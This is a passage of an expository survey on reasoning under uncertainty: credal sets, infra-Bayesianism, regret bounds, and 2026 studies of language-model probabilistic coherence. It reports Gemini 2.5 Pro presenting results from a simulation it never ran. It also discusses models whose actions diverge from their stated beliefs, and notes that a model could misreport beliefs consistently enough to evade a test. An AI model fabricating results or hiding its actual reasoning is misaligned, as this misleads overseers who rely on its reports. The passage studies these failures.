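As the evidence favours one mode, the agent increasingly follows that mode's policy. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, presents this control rule as a response to two problems with maximising expected utility: it takes too much computation, and the agent has to settle its whole policy before it starts. Under the control rule, the agent can be uncertain about its policy in the same way as it is about its environment.

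The control rule saves computation but can explore inefficiently, because it does not plan its exploration. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) compares it with an agent that maximises expected utility in two possible environments. One rewards k consecutive choices of A and the other k consecutive choices of B, with no feedback until then. The maximiser chooses A k times in a row and can then tell which environment it is in. The control rule keeps choosing A or B with equal probability, so it needs about 2ᵏ steps to produce such a run by chance. For k = 20, it needs roughly a million steps instead of 20. One remedy is to follow a single mode for several steps before choosing again.

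An agent is more deeply uncertain about the effects of its actions if it does not know which variables influence which. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent has beliefs about a set of causal models, intervenes on some variables in each period, observes part of what follows and revises its beliefs. The paper's model specifies the possible causal relations, the beliefs, the available actions and the utility separately, and Cox's theorem constrains only the beliefs.

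## Decision-making with sets of probabilities

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing when an act has a range of expected utilities, as replacing the pump did in the broken-machine example. It also needs a way to learn, usually by conditioning every distribution in the set on the evidence and dropping any that gave the evidence probability 0. Several of the main objections to credal sets arise when an agent combines the choice rule with this way of learning, though each looks reasonable on its own.

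### Ellsberg's urn

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard test case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has the right colour. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, black probability q between 0 and 2/3, and yellow probability 2/3 − q.

| Bet pays on | Lowest expected payment | Highest expected payment |
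|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because someone who prefers red to black must think red more probable, and adding the probability of yellow to both sides cannot reverse that. These preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair.

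Three rules for choosing with a credal set treat the urn differently:

- Maximin expected utility: choose the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.
- E-admissibility (Isaac Levi): an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set.
- Maximality (Peter Walley): an option is permissible unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

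Maximin yields the popular choices, since $33.33 is more than $0 and $66.67 is more than $33.33. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preference. They weakened the part of the standard theory that Ellsberg's bettors violate, and added an axiom that an agent indifferent between two acts should never object to hedging between them.

E-admissibility and maximality permit either bet in each pair, because black is more probable than red for some values of q and less probable for others. They therefore allow both the popular pattern and its opposite. Levi allowed agents to use further value judgements to choose among the E-admissible options. An agent that chooses the option whose lowest expected payment is highest makes the popular choices.

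The rules give different answers if the agent must choose between $30 for certain, a bet on black and a bet on yellow. Whatever q is, at least one of the bets is worth $33.33 or more, so the $30 is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits the $30, because neither bet is better than $30 under every distribution. Maximin requires it, because each bet is worth nothing under some distribution.

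However, if the agent can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, its expected payment is $33.33 under every distribution, and it rejects the $30 under all three rules. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that randomising can strictly improve the worst case for an agent with a credal set, while an agent with a single distribution never needs it. The mathematics is the same as in a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution, but here the opponent is fictional and represents only the agent's caution about what it cannot quantify.

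### Dilation

Suppose a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 under every distribution in the set, and A is a proposition about which the agent knows nothing, so its probability a can be anything from 0 to 1. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, someone who knows whether A is true writes the true one of "A" and "not A" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, hiding which side is which. The coin lands with "A" showing. The agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if A is true, and updates each distribution as follows:

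1. Before the toss, "heads and A" had probability a/2, and "tails and not A" had probability (1 − a)/2. Together they had probability 1/2.
2. The new probability of heads is a/2 divided by 1/2, which is a.
3. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads.

If the coin had shown "not A", the new probability of heads would have been 1 − a, which also covers the full interval. The agent therefore knows before looking that its probability for heads will spread from exactly 1/2 to the full interval, whatever it sees. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) named this phenomenon and studied when it occurs.

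White found the result absurd, because the agent knows that the coin is fair and seems to have learned nothing about how it landed. Defenders of credal sets can answer that the message bears on heads under every distribution except the one where a is exactly 1/2. It favours heads if A was probable and tails if A was improbable, and the agent has no idea which. This seems to describe the evidence correctly. Once the agent sees the message, heads and A must have the same probability, so keeping heads at 1/2 would mean setting A to 1/2, and a coin toss is no reason to do that.

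Dilation can still lead an agent to pay to avoid free information. Suppose a maximin agent has $40 and can spend it on a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Without looking at the coin, it values the ticket at $50 and buys it. After looking, the worst-case value of the ticket is $0, so it keeps its $40. If it foresees this, it will pay up to $10 to avoid looking. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with a Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision.

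The same combination of rules can also make an agent reverse its plan. With Ellsberg's urn, a maximin agent chooses the bet on "black or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, both two-colour bets pay. If not, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers the bet on "red or yellow", which is worth at least $33.33, to its own, which might be worth nothing. It would pay money to switch, even though it had allowed for either announcement when it made its choice. If it always switches in this case, its winnings from the bets are the same as if it had chosen "red or yellow" at the start.

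### Elga's bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that credal sets cause trouble even when no new evidence arrives. Suppose an agent cares only about money and gives H, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, a probability from 10% to 80%. It knows that a bookmaker is about to offer it two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
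- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Suppose Bet A loses $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it doesn't, while Bet B pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Together the bets pay $5 whatever the weather. An agent with a single probability p of rain values Bet A at 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B at 25p − 10 dollars. It would refuse A only if p were at least 0.6 and B only if p were at most 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. If the agent instead has a range of probabilities from 10% to 80%, Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. An agent that applies E-admissibility or maximality to each bet separately may then refuse both and give up a certain $5. Levi accepted this consequence, but Elga thought it showed that perfectly rational agents have exact probabilities.

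Elga considered several ways to repair the rules. The agent could evaluate every bet using the midpoint of its probability range, here 45%, but its evidence would then determine exact betting odds, which defenders of credal sets wanted to avoid. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, which would make Bet B attractive. By the same logic, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make someone more confident of rain, although that choice is no evidence about the weather.

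The agent could also plan to accept Bet B if it refuses Bet A. Elga replied with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers Bet B, its payoffs are the same whether she has just refused Bet A or was never offered it, so her earlier refusal should make no difference. Elga thought that, without further explanation, a rule against breaking plans was about as plausible as a superstition.

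Elga had counted maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets, but withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Seidenfeld and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A maximin agent that foresees its own choices works backwards from Bet B. If it has accepted Bet A, it will accept Bet B too, because accepting guarantees $5 while refusing risks an expected loss of $5. If it has refused Bet A, it will refuse Bet B too and end with nothing. It therefore accepts both bets. Elga added that maximin sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid information, as in the coin example.

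### Choosing a policy in advance

All these examples change if the agent chooses a whole policy, which specifies what it will do after every possible observation. Elga's case has four simple policies, with lowest expected gains of $5 for accepting both bets, −$5 for accepting only A, −$7.50 for accepting only B, and $0 for refusing both. Refusing both is worse than accepting both under every distribution, so all three rules exclude it. The policy "look at the coin and buy the ticket whatever it shows" is worth $50 under every distribution, so the agent loses nothing by looking. The policy of keeping the bet on "black or yellow" is still worth $66.67.

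Sally's case shows that this answer requires an agent to stick to its policy. If the agent reconsiders after each observation, using only its updated credal set, it may no longer want to follow that policy. It is hard to say why a person should still follow it, but a designer can build a machine that does, much as a designer can choose an updating rule before any evidence arrives.

The number of policies is a greater obstacle. After ten yes-or-no observations there are 1,024 possible histories, so even a single yes-or-no choice at the end allows 2^1,024 policies. A practical agent needs to decide step by step and still act as the best policy would.

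### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel designed infra-Bayesianism partly to meet this need. Their 2020 online post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* says the theory's main purpose is to solve the problem of nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The problem is especially clear when agents must learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain that a strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may lie outside it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

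An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only part of the environment. It gives a credal set of outcome distributions for each action, and it is true if the real distribution always lies in the set. Within the set, the real distribution may change in any way between rounds, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. Kosoy's example is a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Each hypothesis specifies the average total and allows any division. The program can learn the total from experience, and it prepares for the worst division without trying to predict the actual one.

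To keep its plans consistent, the agent stores more than a set of distributions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. If f(h) is the total reward from a complete history h, the member gives f the value

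- λ × (the expected value of f under μ) + b

The agent evaluates a policy by the lowest such value in the set. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from each member of the set and adds to that member's offset the expected reward they would have contributed. It then rescales the whole set, which does not change how the agent ranks its options.

In the urn example, suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Each member of the set keeps its original weights of 1/3 for red and q for black, and gains an offset of 100 × (2/3 − q) dollars because both two-colour bets would have paid $100 on yellow.

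- "Red or yellow": 33.33 + 66.67 − 100q = 100 − 100q, which is $33.33 at worst
- "Black or yellow": 100q + 66.67 − 100q = $66.67 for every q

The agent keeps its bet on "black or yellow". Yellow was most probable under exactly those distributions that made black improbable. Conditioning each distribution separately discarded this relationship, and the offset preserves it. For an agent with a single distribution, the offset is the same for every remaining option, so it cannot affect the choice and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four simple environments, where their program matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly.

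The offset makes the agent count money it can no longer win. Elga would presumably regard this as a mistake, since Sally cares only about what can still happen. The agent must also remember its policy, because the offset in the coin example depends on whether the agent would have bought the ticket had the coin landed the other way. A designer who wants a maximin agent to plan consistently has to accept both, because without the offset the agent's ranking would change, as it does in the urn example.

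### What the regret bounds guarantee

Most of the mathematical results so far concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action (an "arm") and sees an outcome that determines its reward. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of some benchmark. Here the benchmark is an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not which distributions will occur within it. If V is the best worst-case expected reward per round under the true hypothesis, regret over T rounds is

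- T × V − the expected total reward the agent actually gets

If regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, the average regret per round approaches zero as T increases. With regret of 10√T, for example, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

Standard theory for changing environments often uses a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight. But *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems in which regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The worst-case benchmark avoids this but guarantees less. If the true hypothesis is only that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, an agent that averages 0.7 satisfies the guarantee even if the arm's actual average is 0.8. The agent has to do better if its hypotheses also include "this arm's average reward is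 at least 0.8", because its regret must be low for every true hypothesis, including the most favourable one.

In 2024 Kosoy proved a √T regret bound, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of bandits in which linear equations define the credal sets. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the number of parameters in the hypotheses. They also extended the theory to multi-step episodes in which the environment picks each transition from a set.

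Their learning method resembles the market in logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits when the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's credal sets, and the market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. A true hypothesis therefore cannot keep profiting indefinitely, so the predictions must come to agree with it. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared errors (each at most 1) total at most about 12 with 99% probability, however long the agent plays. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

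Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied a related prediction problem in which a learner may give several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. For any class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds stays constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, up to logarithmic factors.

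None of these bounds limits how much computation the learner needs, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a case where √T regret is possible in polynomial time. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and unknown linear equations link each arm to the average outcomes it allows. The learner's estimate of these equations starts out allowing too few outcomes. Its worst cases are therefore too favourable, which makes the learner optimistic about which hypothesis is true, though it remains pessimistic within each hypothesis. The learner repeats the most promising arm until the average outcome is too far from the estimate, and then widens the estimate, which it needs to do only about log T times.

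Kosoy and Pathak's learner had regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, that reduces the main term from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities) or letting the arms form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces). In these cases, even finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where that task is easy but learning is still hard. If there are only a few separate arms, however, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits gives √T regret efficiently.

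### Ignorance in a universal agent

AIXI, the idealised agent with Solomonoff's universal prior, also has something like a credal set. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. The agent's belief is then the set of all distributions that assign the missing probability to possible continuations.

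If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, which is equivalent to death. The worst-case value over the credal set then equals AIXI's usual value. But if every reward is positive, the two interpretations can lead to different actions.

In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward on step t has weight 2^(−t). If ending is interpreted as death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If ending is interpreted as ignorance about what follows, and every possible reward is 1 or 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 on that step and every later one. This adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing action 2, raising it to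 4/3 and making action 2 the better choice.

The ignorance interpretation also has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the corresponding worst-case value from below. This can fail under the death interpretation if rewards may be negative. But they caution that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of redistributing the missing probability might be better.

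### A single prior on the same problem

Aryal and colleagues tested how much reward an agent gives up by being pessimistic. Their agents chose repeatedly between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents didn't know which was which. In a "safe" world there were no other rewards or losses, while in a "risky" world the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance of that loss per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm gave rewards more often, but treated the safe and risky worlds as a set of possibilities, without assigning them probabilities. The single-prior agents in the table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

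| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Single prior, 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Single prior, 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Single prior, 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution reduced its reward by about 0.4 per pull, because it almost always avoided the better arm. Regret here is measured against an agent that knows which world it is in, a stricter benchmark than the √T bounds use. This regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

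An agent with a single prior can avoid the disaster even if the prior is inaccurate. If the agent already knows which arm pays more often, pulling that arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so avoiding it is best when the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian designer who put that probability at 10% when it was really 99% would have built an equally cautious agent. The experiment favours credal sets mainly where the designer might be wrong by a wide margin and the losses are very unequal. If the designer has good data on how often worlds are risky, an agent using a credal set that ignores the data gives up reward without any benefit.

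Another of their experiments shows a different drawback. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change unpredictably every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm gives more reward for a thousand rounds, because nothing in its hypothesis connects past rounds to the next one. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the two ranges would also choose the second arm at the start, so the guarantee of 0.4 doesn't require a credal set. But a Bayesian who expects the probabilities to stay fairly steady would eventually switch, which would increase its reward if the environment is steady but risk a loss if it is hostile.

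The program runs quickly because it handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corners of each set, and because the update is linear, observations never add corners. Larger problems would need approximations, as they do for an ordinary Bayesian agent, but the program would have to search for the worst case as well as the best policy.

The designer must also decide what the sets contain. If they allow every possible environment, all actions have the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing. If they are too narrow, the truth may lie outside them, in which case the guarantees no longer apply. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment avoided most catastrophes because its designers had included risky worlds among its hypotheses. If they had included only safe worlds, it would have had no reason to avoid the trapped arm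 before the first loss of 1,000.

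## Whether language-model agents reason as the theorem requires

Most AI agents in 2026 run on large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. Nobody designs these models to satisfy R1 to R5, but a researcher can ask one for the probabilities of logically related statements and compare the answers. The number given for a statement A is then treated as (A|X), where X is the model's training plus the text in its input. Even R1 holds only roughly, because most models generate text partly at random and may give two different numbers for the same question.

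### Related questions, unrelated answers

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions about elections, share prices and similar events. Ten scenarios paired an event with its negation. Ten each used six increasingly strict thresholds, so the probability should never rise from one to the next. The other ten each worded one question in two ways. Even the smallest deviation counted as a violation.

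When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book (bets that lose money whatever happens) for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. When the models answered related questions in a single conversation, the share of scenarios that allowed a Dutch book fell to 10% for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

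A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the elementary rules but have no lasting store of beliefs to draw on across separate conversations. Separate conversations still test Cox's requirements more directly, because X differs between them only in the question.

Some of the reworded pairs were not quite equivalent. Nvidia's shares could "dip under" $100 during the day without closing below it, so a coherent forecaster could give those two questions different probabilities. Randomness in the answers will also have produced some small violations.

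Dutch-book tests are stricter than Cox's theorem in one respect, because they allow no change of scale. The robot that reports the square of every probability would fail the negation test but still satisfy R1 to R5. Two of Gemini's incoherent negation pairs, 35% with 88% and 50% with 55%, could come from a single decreasing function S. But no change of scale can make the answers about India and Pakistan coherent, because they give one proposition two plausibilities and so violate R2. A change of scale can't fix the answers about the Donbas either, because it preserves order.

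### How large the inconsistencies are

Counting violations treats a discrepancy of one percentage point the same as one of fifty. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) instead measured the size of the discrepancies. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a share, for 100 combinations of share and date, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the combined range gains 0.011 whatever the return.

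This profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. They can all be made coherent if each may move by up to this amount, and no smaller amount is enough. On average, GPT-OSS-120B's answers needed to move by at most 0.2 percentage points, and those of Mistral Small 3.2 by up to 20. For a fixed list of questions, this distance provides the measure of closeness that Halpern's conjecture lacked.

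The answers became less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding 16 joint questions about two shares raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.0021 on the basic questions. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, and answers to the more closely connected sets were still less coherent. Details with no bearing on returns could increase incoherence tenfold. A good score on a short list of simple questions therefore doesn't show that an agent will stay coherent in a long and cluttered task.

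The result also depends on how the researcher extracts the number, so a designer who wants to treat a model's output as its plausibility must first decide which output to use. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items that each had exactly one of three labels. They read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities both from its internal scores for the next word and from the numbers it wrote out. The probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.293 with the internal scores and 0.122 with the written numbers. With the internal scores, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064, about five times what its random variation would explain, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to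 1.14.

### Updating on evidence

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 100 tosses of a biased coin, one at a time, and recorded the probability each model assigned to heads after each toss. With a uniform prior, the correct value after n heads in t tosses is (n + 1)/(t + 2). The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models' estimates stayed too close to 1/2, and larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. In a second task, larger models were better at inferring a film viewer's type from past ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating.

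Those models had to answer immediately. Many newer models can first write out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning. Filbry and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They used two tasks with 40 runs each and compared the models with an "oracle", a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

- In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows the true probability of each answer for every animal, so the oracle combines the model's own judgements about single questions. This tests whether the model agrees with itself.
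- In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify one of eight fictional proteins from up to six experiments. It receives the prior and the exact distribution of every measurement, so there is a correct posterior to compare with.

Without reasoning, all five models ended both tasks giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an oracle that chose its own questions or experiments did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior on the simple version of ProteinWorld, where a formula gives that posterior. In one example, the correct probability of the leading protein after a single measurement was 0.967, and Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. In 20 Questions, the same model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

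The hard version of ProteinWorld has no such formula, and the usual method is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but, unable to run code, reported results from a simulation it had not run. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. When told not to simulate, it gave that protein and one other a probability of exactly 0, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. With access to Python, it wrote a program that drew a million samples per protein and got 0.266 for the first protein. It matched the oracle over the full set of runs with Python.

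All these models are weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the best current systems may not make the same mistakes. The successes show what weaker models could already do, but in a task where the prompt supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods. Outside the laboratory, an agent usually has to find these for itself.

### Beliefs that shift without evidence

Friedman and Shimony's objection to maximum entropy assumed that a reasoner's present probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested this assumption, called the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), using artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. Models violated it, and the researchers concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

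Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had models answer the same question repeatedly, with the earlier answers visible. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five the model had given independently removed most of the drift. So did further training that penalised differences between early and late probabilities.

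An agent that knows its earlier answers came from its own beliefs learns nothing from them, so its probabilities should not change at all. The martingale property is a weaker requirement, since it allows changes that cancel out on average. An agent that treats its own output as new evidence makes the same mistake as the program that became confident about the prize because it had chosen the left box three times.

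A related experiment explains why a model may have nothing stable to report. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked in a side conversation which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43% of turns, even at the setting that minimises randomness. The models kept to their choice only when it appeared in the text they could see. These models are older, but newer agents can also write down whatever they need to keep fixed.

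### Stated beliefs and actions

An agent's coherent answers are of little use to a supervisor if the agent bases its actions on something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this mismatch in four medical tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives two patients a probability of 30% but diagnoses only one of them, and patients like that one turn out to be ill more often. The model must then have used information that its stated probability left out.

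This happened to some extent in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Because the test assumes nothing about how a model weighs false alarms against missed cases, it can't catch a model that misreports its beliefs skilfully enough to stay consistent.

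Yamin and colleagues also checked the same kind of averaging within the models' stated beliefs. They compared the probability of disease with the weighted average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact about the patient. Models whose actions fitted their stated beliefs did not necessarily do well on this check, so whether a model's beliefs are coherent and whether it acts on them need separate tests.

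Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, specified the costs as well, which let them separate the loss due to wrong beliefs from the loss due to actions that don't fit the stated beliefs. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort made no costly errors on simple tables of past cases with at most one feature. As the number of features rose to five, wrong beliefs became the main source of loss for models that had handled the simple tables perfectly. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the better action only 87% to 90% of the time, even when it was given the probability and the costs.

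### Training a model to be Bayesian

Linlu Qiu and colleagues introduced "Bayesian teaching" in 2026. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, and after each round it sees which flight the user wanted. They trained the model on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses from early rounds, instead of the usual training on the user's true choices. Even the wrong guesses show what a reasoner should conclude from limited evidence, because the true choices depend on preferences that nobody could yet know.

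*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on Gemma 2 9B. The model with Bayesian training agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the one trained on true choices 69%. This advantage is expected, since only the first model had learned from the program. In a more informative test, the researchers overwrote part of each model's internal activity with a pattern representing a particular preference, such as for cheap flights, and checked whether its recommendations changed when the program's would. The model with Bayesian training scored 0.77 and the other 0.52, which is close to chance. Bayesian training had thus produced something like a belief that affected the model's choices, although it was not confined to a single location in the network.

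*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model directly for coherence, using an adversary that searches for Dutch books against the model's answers. The adversary would have the same role as the traders in a logical inductor.

### What the tests imply for Cox's requirements

The failures show why R2 matters in practice. Someone may act differently on a forecast of 10% than on one of 3%, and here the forecasts differed only because of the wording. The failures are not evidence against R1 to R5 as norms, because a norm can be correct even if no one follows it.

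It is harder to tell whether more coherence would make a model more useful. Andrews and Sarkar found that models with more coherent forecasts were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but that may be because generally better models do better at both. Kim and colleagues found that reducing drift did not always bring stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies.

The successes also provide little independent support for the norms. In ProteinWorld, the data came from the same distributions that the prompt described, so Bayes' rule was the best possible method by construction. A fairer test would give the model a wrong prior or none, as in the experiment where a badly chosen single prior led to disaster in risky worlds. These tests also built in R1 by requiring one number per question, so they could not show whether a model would do better with a range.

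### Where to put the Bayesian reasoning

Many developers add no explicit probabilities. They direct agents with written instructions and train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Sun and colleagues' training experiments partly support this approach. Rewarding Qwen3-8B only for good decisions improved its decisions, even with costs it had not seen in training. But its stated beliefs hardly improved, and much of the gain in decisions disappeared when the model had to state a belief before acting. Rewarding only accurate beliefs improved its decisions much less than its beliefs. Reinforcement learning may therefore be enough where only the outcome matters, but it is a poor choice where a person has to check the agent's reasons, unless the training also rewards accurate beliefs.

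Filbry and colleagues propose letting the model update its own probabilities but keeping the current ones in an explicit written record. Their evidence comes from a comparison with BED-LLM, a program that keeps the beliefs outside the model and uses the model only to estimate the probability of a yes or no answer about one animal at a time. Three reasoning models with a plain prompt identified animals about as well as they did inside BED-LLM, and sometimes better. The models were least coherent from one conversation to the next, and the record would carry their beliefs across. People could also inspect it. Filbry and colleagues have not built this system yet, and identifying animals is an easy task for a model to manage without outside help.

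Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving the language model unchanged and using Bayesian decision theory in the layer that directs it. They argue that a fully Bayesian language model would require too much computation, and that uncertainty about the next word is a poor guide to uncertainty about the task. Their controller tracks a few relevant quantities, such as the probability that a piece of code will pass all its tests. It treats each model's message as evidence and consults another tool only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

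The hard part is deciding how much evidence a message provides. Suppose code is as likely to be good as bad, and a reviewing model approves 90% of good code and 30% of bad code. One approval raises the probability that the code is good to 0.75. If releasing bad code means a loss of 10 and a full test means a loss of 2, the controller should run the test, because releasing the code untested has an expected loss of 2.5. A second, independent approval would raise the probability to 0.9, and the controller would then release the code. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.75. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge the problem of correlated evidence and recommend cautious updates. They give design examples but no experiments, so we don't yet know how well such a controller would perform compared with a strong model given good instructions.

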